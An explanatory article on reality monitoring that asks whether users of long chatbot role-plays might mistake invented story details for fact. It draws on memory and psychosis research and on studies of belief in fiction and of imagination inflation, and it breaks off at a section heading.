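# Reality monitoring and immersive role-play with language models

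## What is reality monitoring, and what could go wrong in a role-play chat?

Reality monitoring is how people tell what they perceived, or what really happened, from what they only imagined. It might fail in a hypothetical chat where a user and a chatbot spend several weeks writing a spy story set in Trieste. The user, who once went there on holiday, includes a real shipping office on the waterfront. The chatbot invents a listening post in its attic, run by Yugoslav intelligence until 1961. Two months later, the user describes the building to a friend and mistakenly presents the listening post as local history.

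A novel could have caused the same small mistake, but in immersive role-play the user also helps write the story. Immersive role-play here means a long chat in which user and model speak as characters or develop a "what if" from the inside. The user writes it with a program that will also answer real questions about Trieste in the same window. Psychologists have a fairly well-developed account of how people mix up the sources of their memories, but much of it is based on word lists and short sentences, so applying it to chatbots takes some care.

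### How people work out where a memory came from

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that memories carry no label marking them as fact or fiction, and that people infer where a memory came from by what it is like to remember it. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* reports that memories of perceived events tend to hold more sensory detail and more about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to hold more traces of the deliberate mental effort of producing them. These differences are only averages, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking experiences, so the inference will sometimes go wrong even when the person does nothing unusual.

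*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) made this account part of a wider one. Source monitoring is working out where a memory, belief or idea came from, such as whether one read about a space alien invasion in a tabloid or a news magazine. Reality monitoring became the part that separates what was perceived from what was imagined. The worry about stories is as old as the framework, since the 1993 paper already covers the incorporation of fiction into fact.

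Most of these judgements are quick. For example, someone has a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party and takes it as real. With a slower check, the person might recall that Frank was out of town that week and reject the memory. Johnson and Mitchell note that people tend to make the slower check when a mistake would matter. A mistake in a remark to a friend about a building in Trieste wouldn't matter, so the person probably relies on the quick judgement.

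The quick judgement can fail even with simple material. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle" as well, presumably because they thought of it at the time and later mistook the thought for a word on the list. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, ran a more controlled version with 45 healthy young adults, who saw or heard familiar pairs such as "Bacon and Eggs". On some trials the second word was missing and they had to supply it themselves, aloud or in their heads. Soon afterwards they judged whether each second word had been presented to them, had been imagined, or was new. They were more accurate when they had spoken than when they had only thought, and less accurate when they had heard the material than when they had seen it.

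Participants also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. This is an externalising bias, a tendency to attribute self-generated material to an outside source when unsure. One explanation, which Garrison and colleagues take from Johnson and Raye's work, is the "it had to be you" effect: people assume they would remember inventing something, so they conclude that whatever they don't remember inventing came from elsewhere. The study establishes that healthy people make such errors, but it used single words and tested memory within minutes, so it doesn't show how often people would make them after six weeks of co-writing a spy story.

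So "tagging" a memory as fiction is shorthand for an inference made at the moment of remembering. On this account, if a chatbot reminds the user that the attic is invented, the user may later recall the attic with or without the reminder.

Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, think this goes slightly too far. Adults know that Santa Claus is fictional, even though a man who looks like him could exist and hardly anyone could name the source from which they learned about him. Gander and colleagues therefore propose that people link a piece of information directly to the concept of fiction when they first take it in. This link is fairly close to a tag after all, but it is fragile. A distracted person may form it weakly or not at all, and they theorize that people treat information as factual unless something marks it otherwise. The proposal is theoretical,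 and the paper sets out experiments that could test it.

### Three mistakes that look alike

The phrase "confusing fantasy and reality" could describe at least three different mistakes by the user in Trieste, and each needs different evidence.

The user may forget **who produced the idea** of the attic. This is the closest of the three to what laboratory tasks measure. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had pairs of students take turns producing words in a conversation while others listened. Speakers told their own words from their partner's more easily than listeners told the two speakers apart. That is mildly reassuring for chatbot users, who are always one of the two speakers. But ideas in a co-written story are harder to attribute than single words, because each side elaborates on what the other has just supplied. If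 the externalising bias carries over, users will tend to credit the model with their own ideas. A hunch that the user typed in week one could then look, in week five, like something the chatbot had brought up independently. No word-list experiment tests that last step.

The user may correctly remember who wrote the line and still mistake part of a story for a claim about the world. This mistake matters most in the invented example, and the classic account handles it least well. The user really did read about the listening post on a screen, so "I read it" is a correct answer about where the idea came from, but it doesn't settle whether the idea is true.

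Gander and colleagues criticize source monitoring in general on the grounds that a single source can carry both fact and fiction, so identifying the source doesn't show which one a person is remembering. They also cite studies in which readers got similar stories labeled "fact" or "fiction". The resulting memories hardly differed in clarity or visual detail, so the way a memory feels gives little sign that it came from fiction.

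On their view, role-play makes this harder still because it happens as an event in the player's own life. After a live game, a player has to remember that the king's assassination was pretend but that they really did hide in the forest. Someone typing at a desk has much less bodily experience to confuse with the story, so the argument applies less strongly to role-play in a chat.

Their theory gives people three ways to recover whether a remembered detail was fact or fiction. The user can ask whether the content is possible, which would rule out a dragon in the attic but not a Cold War listening post in Trieste. The user can try to recall the source, but the same chatbot also gave correct ferry times, so remembering the source doesn't settle the question. That leaves the detail's link to the concept of fiction, which depends on how much attention the user was paying to the frame when the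 detail first appeared. The frame is the shared understanding that what is being said belongs to a story, a game or a "what if".

A user may come to believe something false about what the speaker is, such as that the spymaster in the story is a person or that the software behind it is a conscious being with wishes of its own. Someone can believe this and still remember the conversation accurately. Mistaking the story for fact is a separate error, and either can occur without the other. A user who knows that a program wrote every word can still repeat the story's listening post as history. Another may believe that the character suffers when the chat closes, despite knowing that the plot is fiction.

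These mistakes need different remedies. An AI disclosure, which is a notice that the user is talking to a machine, addresses only the mistake about the speaker. The mistake about status needs a frame reminder, which is a message or interface cue that the current content is fiction or speculation. In the spy story, a user could see "I am an AI" on every line and still not know whether what the chatbot says about the attic is fiction.

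### How a chatbot keeps a story going

A language model writes by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text in its context window. It adds each token to that text and predicts again. If someone describes a spymaster near the top of the text, a plausible continuation is whatever a spymaster would say next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that the opening description is short and the conversation keeps growing, so later turns can extend the character or overwrite it. A user can therefore change the role a lot without meaning to. Services with stored memories also keep information from earlier chats and supply it to new ones, so the spymaster can continue the story in a later session.

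Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the answering player never picks an object. The model gives replies that fit its earlier ones, and if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, a different object may appear. Similarly, the attic story need not be based on any file on Yugoslav intelligence. If the user asks why the post closed in 1961, the chatbot can supply a reason that fits the story so far. This is one reason for caution when users ask a character whether the story is real.

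Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a more recent version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that the ordinary helpful assistant is itself something like a character, which developers refine by further training, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a user who drops the spy talk and asks a plain question is still talking to a character, but a more trustworthy one, because its developers trained it towards accuracy.

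The prompt doesn't fully determine how a character behaves either. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed stories from a fixed point and compared the characters' behaviour with what the original author wrote next. Where the model's behaviour differed from the assigned character's, the model was more cautious. That caution may not hold in every kind of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated 100 conversations on each of several topics, up to 15 turns long, and tracked how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant pattern. It stayed close during coding and writing, but moved much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness. Another model played the user throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what people believe afterwards. It does hint that a model may stay closer to its usual pattern in a spy story, which both sides treat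 as writing, than in open-ended speculation about whether the chatbot is conscious.

Memory features have become much more active over the past two years. When ChatGPT's first version launched in April 2024, it mostly saved details when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that draws on past chats without being asked, then rebuilt the memory system around it in 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system remembers. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory saved from it, and temporary chats create no memories.

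This could lead to an error familiar from research on human memory. A note such as "interested in the listening post on the Trieste waterfront" could outlast the chat in which everyone knew the post was invented. The chatbot might then mention the post outside the role-play, during a conversation about holiday plans. Nothing about the mechanism rules this out, but whether it happens often is an empirical question.

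### Telling apart, and leaning towards "real"

The natural way to measure the mistake about status is to show users statements from their own chats, some true and some invented for the story, and ask which are real. Calling a true statement real is a hit, and calling an invented one real is a false alarm. Counting only false alarms would be misleading, because two different changes can increase their number.

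Discriminability is how well a person tells the two kinds apart. The criterion is how readily the person answers "real" when unsure. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this sort of judgement, computes them from the same two percentages:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 20% becomes about −0.84. A d′ of zero means the user can't tell true statements from invented ones. A c of zero means the user doesn't favour either answer, and a negative c means the user leans towards answering "real". The formulas assume, mainly for convenience, that the user's evidence for both kinds of statement follows normal curves of equal spread.

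The following numbers are invented.

| The user | True items called real | Story items called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After becoming readier to say "real" | 95% | 35% | 2.03 | −0.63 |
| After becoming worse at telling apart | 76% | 39% | 0.99 | −0.21 |

Suppose a user judges a list that includes 40 story items and at first accepts 8 of them as real. After becoming more willing to say "real", the same user accepts 14, although discrimination has hardly changed, with d′ falling only from 2.12 to 2.03. In the last row, the user accepts a similar number of story items, about 16, but has lost much of the ability to tell true statements from fiction and has begun to reject true statements as well.

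A frame reminder could reduce false alarms without improving discriminability. If it only made users more suspicious of everything, they would accept fewer fictional claims as fact, but also fewer true ones. A good test of reminders therefore needs to include true items as well as fictional ones.

Memory researchers design experiments around this distinction. In *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex*, Moseley, Mitrenga and colleagues (2018) had volunteers hear 50 words and imagine another 50 in the same man's voice. The volunteers then classified these words and 50 new ones as heard, imagined or new. The team applied a weak electrical current to the scalp during learning in one experiment and during the test in another. They predicted that stimulation during learning would bias answers towards "heard", and that stimulation during the test would reduce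 accuracy in general. They found neither effect. We can learn little about chatbots from this result, but the separate predictions for learning and testing are a good model for studying them.

### Where psychosis comes in

None of the invented users above is ill. Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with shared reality, typically with delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought. A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in response to contrary evidence. The user who says "oh, that was from my story" when the friend looks puzzled has made an ordinary source error and corrected it within seconds. To be deluded, the user would have to keep believing in the listening post after hearing the friend's doubts, visiting the attic and probably encountering much more contrary evidence.

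Garrison and colleagues suggest that weak reality monitoring might contribute to delusions at two points. First, a person may fail to recognise a thought as their own and believe it came from outside. Later, their reasoning may fail to reject the resulting belief. They base this partly on studies of patients with schizophrenia, who tend to do worse on reality monitoring tasks even when they recognise the items well enough. But misremembering where a word came from is much less serious than having a delusion, and most people who do it never develop one.

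## What does psychosis research show about reality monitoring?

If weak reality monitoring contributes to psychosis, people who hallucinate should mistake imagined events for real ones more often than similar people who don't. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, mostly with people who hear voices. Patients make more of these mistakes on average, but the difference is moderate, and a very large study of the general population found no link between hallucinations and these mistakes.

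### Bentall's proposal and the standard test

The psychologist Richard Bentall proposed in 1990 that a hallucination starts as an ordinary inner event, such as silent self-talk. Someone who thinks "you left the door unlocked" and doesn't recognise the thought as their own may experience it as another person speaking. According to *Cognitive Attachment Model of Voices*, Bentall's account claims that people prone to hallucinations are worse at telling inner events from outer ones (discriminability) and that, when they get it wrong, they tend to judge the event as outer (criterion). Either claim could be true without the other.

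The article *Hallucinations* describes both Bentall's theory and one by Morrison. Morrison agrees that people attribute inner events to an outside source, but argues that they do so because they are motivated to disown intrusive, unwelcome thoughts. Their ability to judge sources could therefore be normal.

Moseley, Aleman and colleagues used a typical version of the test in *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (2021). A screen shows "HEAR" or "IMAGINE" for one second, then a word for three seconds. After "HEAR", headphones play a recording of a man saying the word. After "IMAGINE", the headphones stay silent and the participant imagines hearing the word. After all 48 words, the test repeats them in random order along with 24 new ones, and the participant answers "heard", "imagined" or "new" to each. Bentall's account predicts that people who hallucinate will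 more often answer "heard" to words they only imagined.

Reality monitoring tasks test memory, whereas a hallucination happens in the present. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues (2017) note in *Testing continuum models of psychosis* that judging a memory and judging a current experience might use overlapping mental operations, but that is an assumption. In a different task, which tests judgments made closer to the moment of hearing, participants listen to short bursts of noise, some with a faint voice in them, and say after each one whether they heard speech. A false alarm means reporting a voice that wasn't there.

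### What patients get wrong

*Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies* (Brookwell, Bentall and Varese, 2013) combined 15 studies that compared 240 patients who hallucinated with 249 who had similar diagnoses but didn't hallucinate. Comparing patients with other patients is useful because medication or long illness could lower scores in either group. Across the tasks, the hallucinating patients showed a moderate-to-large bias to attribute material they had produced themselves to an outside source. The bias was about as strong with neutral material as with emotional material.

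The median sample in those studies was 30 people, according to *Measurement practices in hallucinations research*. A sample that small gives a reasonably precise estimate only if the true correlation is around .70, which would be very large for psychology. Small studies also tend to exaggerate effects, because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

*Understanding source monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis* (Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, 2022) covers much more data, from 44 studies with 1,566 patients and 1,175 healthy people. It also separates the kinds of error. Each number below is a standardised mean difference, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

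| Kind of error | Patients compared with healthy people | Patients with hallucinations compared with patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing one's own item to an outside source | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Attributing an outside item to oneself | 0.37 | small, not significant |
| Confusing two outside sources, such as a written and a spoken word | 0.40 | small, not significant |
| Confusing two inner sources, such as a word said and a word only thought | 0.51 | small, not significant |

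A difference of 0.41 is real but modest. If scores are normally distributed, the average hallucinating patient makes more externalising errors than about 66% of patients who don't hallucinate. The two groups overlap too much for the test to reliably identify who hears voices.

The comparison with healthy people gives only limited support to the idea that patients are biased towards attributing things to external sources. Patients more often mistook internal sources for external ones, but they also made more of the reverse error and more often confused one external source with another, which looks more like a general difficulty with identifying sources. The externalising error stands out only when patients who hallucinate are compared with patients who don't, and that comparison includes 451 people. Even there, ten studies measured externalising errors and only three to seven measured each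 of the other outcomes, so some of the contrast may come from having more data. When Damiani and colleagues corrected for studies that probably went unpublished, the externalising difference fell slightly, to 0.37.

A later meta-analysis, *The noise in our brain* (Damiani, Cavicchioli and colleagues, 2024), examined discriminability and response bias directly. Patients were worse than healthy people at telling sources apart, with a difference of 0.65. The difference in response bias was nearly as large, at 0.59, but it was not statistically significant, so the studies must have disagreed a lot or been few. Bentall's claim about poorer discrimination therefore has firmer support than the claim about response bias.

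Individual studies often fail to find the effect. In *Is it inside my head?*, Fivel, Lavandier and colleagues (2026) tested 23 patients with schizophrenia and 24 healthy people in France. They suspected that patients attribute their thoughts to an outside source partly because they have trouble hearing where sounds come from. So they played short vocal sounds through headphones, some processed to seem to come from inside the head and others from a room around the listener.

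Patients confused the two kinds of sound in both directions, and did so more often than the healthy group. They placed the "inside" sounds outside their heads with a probability of about 22%, against 14% for the healthy group, and the room-like sounds outside with a probability of 71%, against 92%. These confusions had no detectable relation to performance on the word test. On that test, patients were worse at recognising imagined words as imagined, but they made no more of the crucial "heard" errors than the healthy group did.

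Fivel and colleagues note that their patients had fairly mild symptoms and that seven of the 23 had no hallucinations. The small sample is probably just as important, because a study this size would detect a true difference of 0.4 only about a quarter of the time. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the meta-analyses.

In *Continuities and Discontinuities in the Cognitive Mechanisms*, Moseley, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2022) tested 31 patients who were in their first months of treatment for psychosis and heard voices at least weekly. Compared with 33 people who didn't hear voices, the patients performed differently on the speech-in-noise task and on tests of attention and of suppressing old memories, but their source memory was intact. The study was planned to detect an effect size of 0.7, which now looks optimistic, so it may have missed a smaller difference in source memory.

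### What the brain evidence adds

Brain imaging links reality monitoring to the medial prefrontal cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia*, Kowalski, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 imaging studies of patients and concluded that this area and speech-processing parts of the temporal lobe contribute to source monitoring.

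The paracingulate sulcus, a groove near the medial prefrontal cortex, varies in length from person to person. *Modality-general and modality-specific processes in hallucinations* (Fernyhough, 2019) describes a study of patients with schizophrenia in which a groove one centimetre shorter in the left hemisphere was associated with a 19.9% higher likelihood of hallucinations, regardless of which sense the hallucinations involved.

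That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a short groove causes hallucinations by weakening reality monitoring. Stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex didn't have the effects that Moseley, Mitrenga and colleagues predicted. Fernyhough also notes that if people hallucinate because of a general fault in separating imagery from perception, they should presumably hallucinate smells about as often as voices, but they hallucinate voices more often. Voices may matter more to people, but a general theory has to explain the difference.

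Alternatively, the monitoring may work normally while the inner event is unusually strong. In 2023, the neuroscientists Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming proposed that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals and treats the result as real if its strength crosses a threshold. They asked volunteers to imagine a pattern of tilted lines while looking at visual noise. On one trial per person, a faint real pattern might also fade in. The volunteers' answers fitted the threshold model better than one in which people recognise their imagery by remembering that they meant to produce it.

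On this view, someone might hear a voice because their inner speech is unusually vivid or because their threshold is low. Garrison and colleagues similarly suggest that overactive speech areas could produce inner speech so lifelike that a person with normal source monitoring would still mistake it for a voice. A memory test for words could fail to detect this.

### People without a psychotic illness

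Many people occasionally hear their name when nobody has called it. According to continuum models of psychosis, such experiences occur throughout the population, and the same mental processes produce them in patients and in everyone else. If so, healthy people who report more of them should also make more source errors.

Most chatbot users are not psychosis patients, but if source errors rise gradually with odd experiences in the general population, a simple memory test might still identify the users most likely to confuse story with fact.

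Brookwell and colleagues found a moderate-to-large bias in studies of healthy people prone to hallucinations, but they had only nine such studies across all tasks. Three of these tested source monitoring, as Garrison and colleagues point out, and only one of the three had been published.

Moseley and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a multisite study. They registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, then tested 1,394 people, 594 in laboratories and 800 online. Participants took the word test and answered 32 yes-or-no questions about odd experiences, such as hearing noises with nothing around to explain them.

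The correlation between these odd experiences and calling imagined words "heard" was .02, with a 95% confidence interval from −.03 to .07. The study was large enough to reject any correlation of .1 or more in either direction. Overall accuracy at naming the source of a remembered word wasn't related to odd experiences either.

A link did appear on the speech-in-noise task, which only the laboratory participants took. People who reported more odd experiences had more false alarms, but the correlation was only .14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. They also detected real speech more often, and their ability to tell speech from noise was not measurably worse. So they were slightly more willing to answer "yes" when unsure, which is a difference in criterion.

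Two smaller studies found no reliable link between source memory and proneness to hearing voices. Garrison and colleagues screened 677 adults for this proneness and invited people from the top and bottom quarters. The 25 high scorers correctly remembered whether they had seen or imagined a word 84% of the time, and the 22 low scorers 85%. Both groups showed an externalising bias, which wasn't reliably stronger in the high scorers. In a second experiment, 124 students and staff tried to remember whether they had said words aloud or silently, and their performance did not correlate significantly with proneness.

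Alderson-Day, Smailes and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional inhibition but not source memory is related to hallucination-proneness*, tested 76 people at a university and found almost no correlation (−.02) between source memory and hallucination-proneness. Hallucination-proneness did correlate (.23) with errors on another task, in which participants looked at pictures in three separate runs and had to say whether each had already appeared in the current run. People more prone to hallucinations were more likely to say "yes" wrongly to a picture they remembered from an earlier run. The researchers interpret this as trouble suppressing old memories, and intrusive thoughts statistically explained the link. The sample was small and the result only just reached significance, so the study needs repeating.

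Defenders of a continuum can reply that most people in these samples rarely have odd experiences, and that hearing your name called once a year may have little in common with hearing a voice comment on you every day. But 50 people in the multisite study scored at least as high as the average patient with psychosis. Moseley and colleagues' 2022 study also tested 26 members of spiritualist communities who heard voices regularly, weren't distressed by them and had no diagnosis. They differed from a matched group only on the speech-in-noise task.

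The choice of task could also matter. Participants in the multisite study imagined words that were already on the screen, whereas participants in some older studies came up with the words themselves, which is closer to having a thought of one's own. This difference might explain the multisite study's null result, but it doesn't explain the results of the smaller studies, because their participants completed word pairs themselves.

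Source errors may contribute to hallucinations only in people who are ill. The clinical finding itself might also shrink in a large preregistered study of patients, which Moseley and colleagues say the field still needs. Either way, a source memory test currently looks like a poor way to find vulnerable people among a chatbot's ordinary users.

### From hallucinations to delusions

A hallucination is an experience rather than a belief, so people can hear a voice and know that nobody is there. The worry about role-play is mostly about delusions, which are beliefs, so evidence about voices is relevant only if source errors also help to produce delusions.

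In *The Reality Monitoring Deficit as a Common Neuropsychological Correlate*, Radaelli, Benedetti and colleagues (2013) tested reality monitoring in 98 patients and 50 healthy people in Milan. The patients included 54 people with schizophrenia, 35 of whom were delusional at the time. The other 44 had recovered from depression at least a year earlier, and 21 of them had been delusional while depressed. Everyone learned words by filling in missing letters, looking at pictures or listening to the experimenter, and was later asked where each word had come from.

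Patients with schizophrenia and current delusions, and patients with depression and past delusions, used a laxer criterion for words they had produced themselves. Patients who had schizophrenia without current delusions, or depression without past ones, resembled the healthy group. The pattern appeared in two different illnesses, which makes it less likely to be a side effect of schizophrenia in general. It also appeared in people who had been well for a year, so a lax criterion alone can't keep someone deluded.

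The direction of the error is harder to interpret. Radaelli and colleagues describe the criterion as a person's readiness to attribute an item to a given source. By that definition, a lax criterion for self-produced words means answering "I made that one" too easily, the opposite of what Bentall's account predicts. They describe the result as a bias against externalising, and suggest that lax standards could lead people to mistake imagined events for perceived ones "or the opposite". The ability to tell sources apart also doesn't vary consistently with delusions, since for self-produced words it was lowest in the depressed patients who had never been delusional.

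The wider literature is just as mixed. Kowalski and colleagues cite evidence that patients who mistake their own speech for someone else's tend to have more delusions. But Damiani and colleagues' 2022 review included 19 studies that compared source monitoring with the severity of symptoms, and only seven found that worse performance went with worse symptoms of any kind. So source errors may play a part in delusions, but the evidence is weaker than it is for hearing voices.

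In 2000, the philosopher Gregory Currie suggested a more direct route from imagination to delusion. He argued that some people with delusions imagine what they say rather than believe it, and mistake their imagining for a belief. On his account, a man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife is imagining this and wrongly thinks he believes it, so his mistake is about his own state of mind and only indirectly about his wife.

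This would explain some strange features of delusions. The man may go on eating dinner with the supposed impostor and never report his real wife missing, which is baffling if he believes she is gone but makes sense if he is only imagining it. It would also explain why evidence makes so little difference, since people don't need evidence to imagine something.

The main objection is that many people do act on their delusions. They move house to escape persecutors, refuse food they think is poisoned, and sometimes attack the supposed impostor. They are often terrified, and they draw further conclusions from the delusion. In 2005, the philosophers Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defended the usual view, that delusions are beliefs, against Currie. Sincerely asserting a claim, fearing what follows from it and acting on it seems to be most of what believing it involves. The cases of inaction may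 also have other explanations. The man may say nothing to the police because he expects them to take him to hospital.

Currie could reply that the account covers only some delusions, and it seems most plausible for those people hardly act on. But it is difficult to test. In the word experiments, participants report where an item came from, and asking a patient whether a word was "heard" can't show whether they believe something or merely imagine it.

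Of the theories here, Currie's is the closest to the worry about immersive role-play, where a user spends weeks deliberately imagining something. It suggests that the user might go from imagining a listening post in Trieste to thinking they believe in it, without ever forgetting who wrote the story. But Currie was describing people who are already ill, and offered no evidence that long practice at imagining causes delusions.

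### What carries over to a chat

In Bentall's account, people who hallucinate mistake something from their own minds for something from outside. A user who believes the invented listening post existed has made a different mistake, because the chatbot's words did come from outside. They could make this mistake even with a perfect score on the hear-or-imagine test.

Users can still make the laboratory error of attributing their own contributions to an outside source, for example by later mistaking a hunch from week one for the chatbot's idea. But healthy people in the multisite study more often made the opposite error. On average, they mistook about 6.3 heard words for imagined ones and 4.0 imagined words for heard ones.

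Being deeply absorbed might make such mistakes more likely. *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms* reports that participants who scored higher on absorption, a tendency to get lost in what one is imagining or doing, were worse at identifying which items they had produced themselves, although they recognised those items about as well as others did. The correlation between absorption and correct source judgements was −.25. The study measured absorption as a lasting trait, so it doesn't show that an absorbing evening of role-play would have the same effect.

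Remembering whether the chatbot mentioned the attic in the story or in answer to a real question is more like separating two outside sources. Patients were worse than healthy people at separating such sources, by 0.40, whether or not they hallucinated. Someone with a psychotic illness might therefore find it harder than most to keep story turns and factual turns apart. Alderson-Day and colleagues' picture task is similar, since the item is familiar and the difficulty is remembering which occasion it belongs to. But the separate runs of pictures had clear boundaries, while a single chat can go from spy fiction to ferry times and back within a minute.

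Dijkstra and Fleming's threshold helps least here because, although a vivid mental image may feel more real than a faint one, an invented address looks the same on screen as a genuine one. The user has to judge whether a sentence is true, which none of the source tests asked participants to do.

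## Do people come to believe stories they read, imagine or invent?

Psychologists who study fiction often give people a story containing some false claims, then ask them whether those claims are true. Healthy readers come to believe some of them. In other experiments, people became a little more confident that childhood events they had only imagined had really happened, or remembered seeing details in a film that they had in fact invented. None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so each matches only one part of a role-play: reading the replies, imagining the scene, supplying half the plot, or acting within the story.

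People who believe a claim from a story may have forgotten where they got it, or they may remember that it came from a story and believe it anyway. Reminding people of the source could help those who have forgotten it, but someone would have to tell the others that the claim itself is false.

### Reading a story

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning facts from fiction*, gave people short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false. A character might remark in passing that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. After a short delay, they took a general knowledge test. Correct claims improved their answers, and false ones led them to give the wrong answer more often, even on some fairly well-known facts. Warning readers about the errors didn't reduce this effect, according to *Learning errors from fiction* (2006).

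The readers could usually say that an answer had appeared in a story, but they also tended to think, wrongly, that they had known it before the experiment. The user in Trieste might likewise tell the friend that the listening post came up in a chat but that they had already read about it years ago.

A quiz answer is only weak evidence of belief, though. Someone who is stuck may write down whatever comes to mind, and a story from ten minutes ago comes to mind easily.

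Asking people how far they agree with a claim measures belief more directly. In 1997, the psychologists Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis had students read a story whose characters discussed dubious claims, such as that mental illness is contagious. The story made students agree more with these claims if it was set at another university, but had little effect if it was set at their own, perhaps because a familiar setting made them check what they read. When Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock repeated the experiment in 1999, stories again changed beliefs, but the setting made no reliable difference. Knowing Trieste may therefore not protect a user from believing false claims in a story set there.

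In experiments published in 2000, Green and Brock studied absorption in a story, which they call transportation. People read about a psychiatric patient who kills a small girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more strongly with beliefs that fitted the story, such as the belief that psychiatric patients should have less freedom to leave hospital. Whether readers were told the story was fiction or a true report made no detectable difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards.

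These readers had just seen the label, so forgetting it is an unlikely explanation. They may not have been mistaken about the story, since a novel can give someone a reason to worry about hospital security without persuading them that the murder happened. Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than manipulating it, so people who already held such views may have found the story more gripping.

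Forgetting could matter more as time passes. In 2007, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave 81 people either a story containing true and false assertions or an unrelated story. The false assertions affected readers' beliefs strongly straight away, and more strongly in a group tested two weeks later. Readers tested straight away were less certain of their beliefs than people who had not read the story, but those tested two weeks later were just as certain.

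Psychologists call this growth a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a claim because they distrust its source, then forget the reason for distrust sooner than they forget the claim. If so, a reader who is sensibly cautious about a story at first could still believe part of it weeks later. However, Appel and Richter tested different people at the two delays, so they did not measure how any one person's belief changed. Stronger belief also doesn't by itself show that the reader has forgotten the source.

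### Imagining an event

Role-play involves more than reading, because the user has to picture a scene well enough to decide what their character does next. Imagining an event can make people more confident that it really happened to them, an effect called imagination inflation. In 1996, Maryanne Garry and colleagues asked 38 people how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, the participants spent about a minute imagining some of the events, such as tripping and breaking a window with their hand, and then rated the whole list again. Among those who imagined breaking the window, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who didn't imagine it.

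Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy objected in 2001 that much of the change could be regression to the mean. People who give an event the lowest possible rating can only repeat it or go higher, and some low ratings are partly due to carelessness, so second ratings tend to be higher whatever happens in between. Garry and colleagues replied that this should affect imagined and unimagined events equally, so it can't explain a gap between them. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that only the gap is evidence that imagining an event has an effect. For the window, that gap is 12 percentage points rather than 24.

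The ratings measure confidence, so they don't show whether anyone remembered breaking a window. Imagining the accident may just have made it seem more plausible.

Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger tested memory more directly in 1998, using trivial actions such as breaking a toothpick. Participants performed some actions in the first session and imagined actions up to five times each in a later one. When they were then asked which actions they had performed in the first session, they made more source errors, claiming to have performed actions they had only imagined, the more often they had imagined them. This is one of the few experiments that varied the amount of imagining, and someone who spends weeks on one spy story will imagine the same attic far more than five times.

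Rates are much higher when another person vouches for the event. The psychologist Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated a 1995 experiment in which researchers, with help from a relative, persuaded some people that they had once got lost in a shopping mall. Murphy's 123 participants completed a survey and two interviews about real and invented childhood events. The team coded 35% as reporting a false memory of getting lost, compared with 25% in the original experiment.

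People who hear that an older relative remembers the event have good reason to believe it happened and to search their memory for it. A user writing a spy story normally has no such reason, so this rate is better evidence of the effect of trusted testimony than of the effect of imagination.

### Inventing the answer oneself

The best evidence on whether people come to believe their own inventions comes from research on police interviews. In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed people a nine-minute clip from a film. An interviewer then asked them about the clip, including questions about things that were never in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when they were certain.

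After a delay, participants went through a list of details and said whether they remembered seeing each one in the film and whether they remembered discussing it in the interview. Some people who had been forced to guess remembered seeing details they had invented. Psychologists call this the forced fabrication or forced confabulation effect. It differs from learning a false fact from a novel, because these people invented the false details themselves and knew it at the time.

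People can come to remember whole invented episodes, given enough time. Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza showed participants a film scene in which a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, loses her balance and knocks food off a table. An interviewer falsely told them that a prank had caused the fall, then pressed them to say what the prank was and who did it. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, a review by Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), reports that after one week, participants who had been warned about the misleading questions showed no reliable effect. After eight weeks, people included the prank in their free accounts of the film, whether or not they had been warned, and even if they had rejected it at one week.

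Chrobak and Zaragoza think people are more likely to come to believe an invention when it explains something they really saw. The counsellor did fall, and an invented prank would explain why. In the same way, an invented listening post would explain a locked attic door that the user remembers from a holiday. By this reasoning, a story built around real places and puzzling real details would be riskier than one about dragons, although no one has tested that in a chat.

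### When the interviewer says "That's right"

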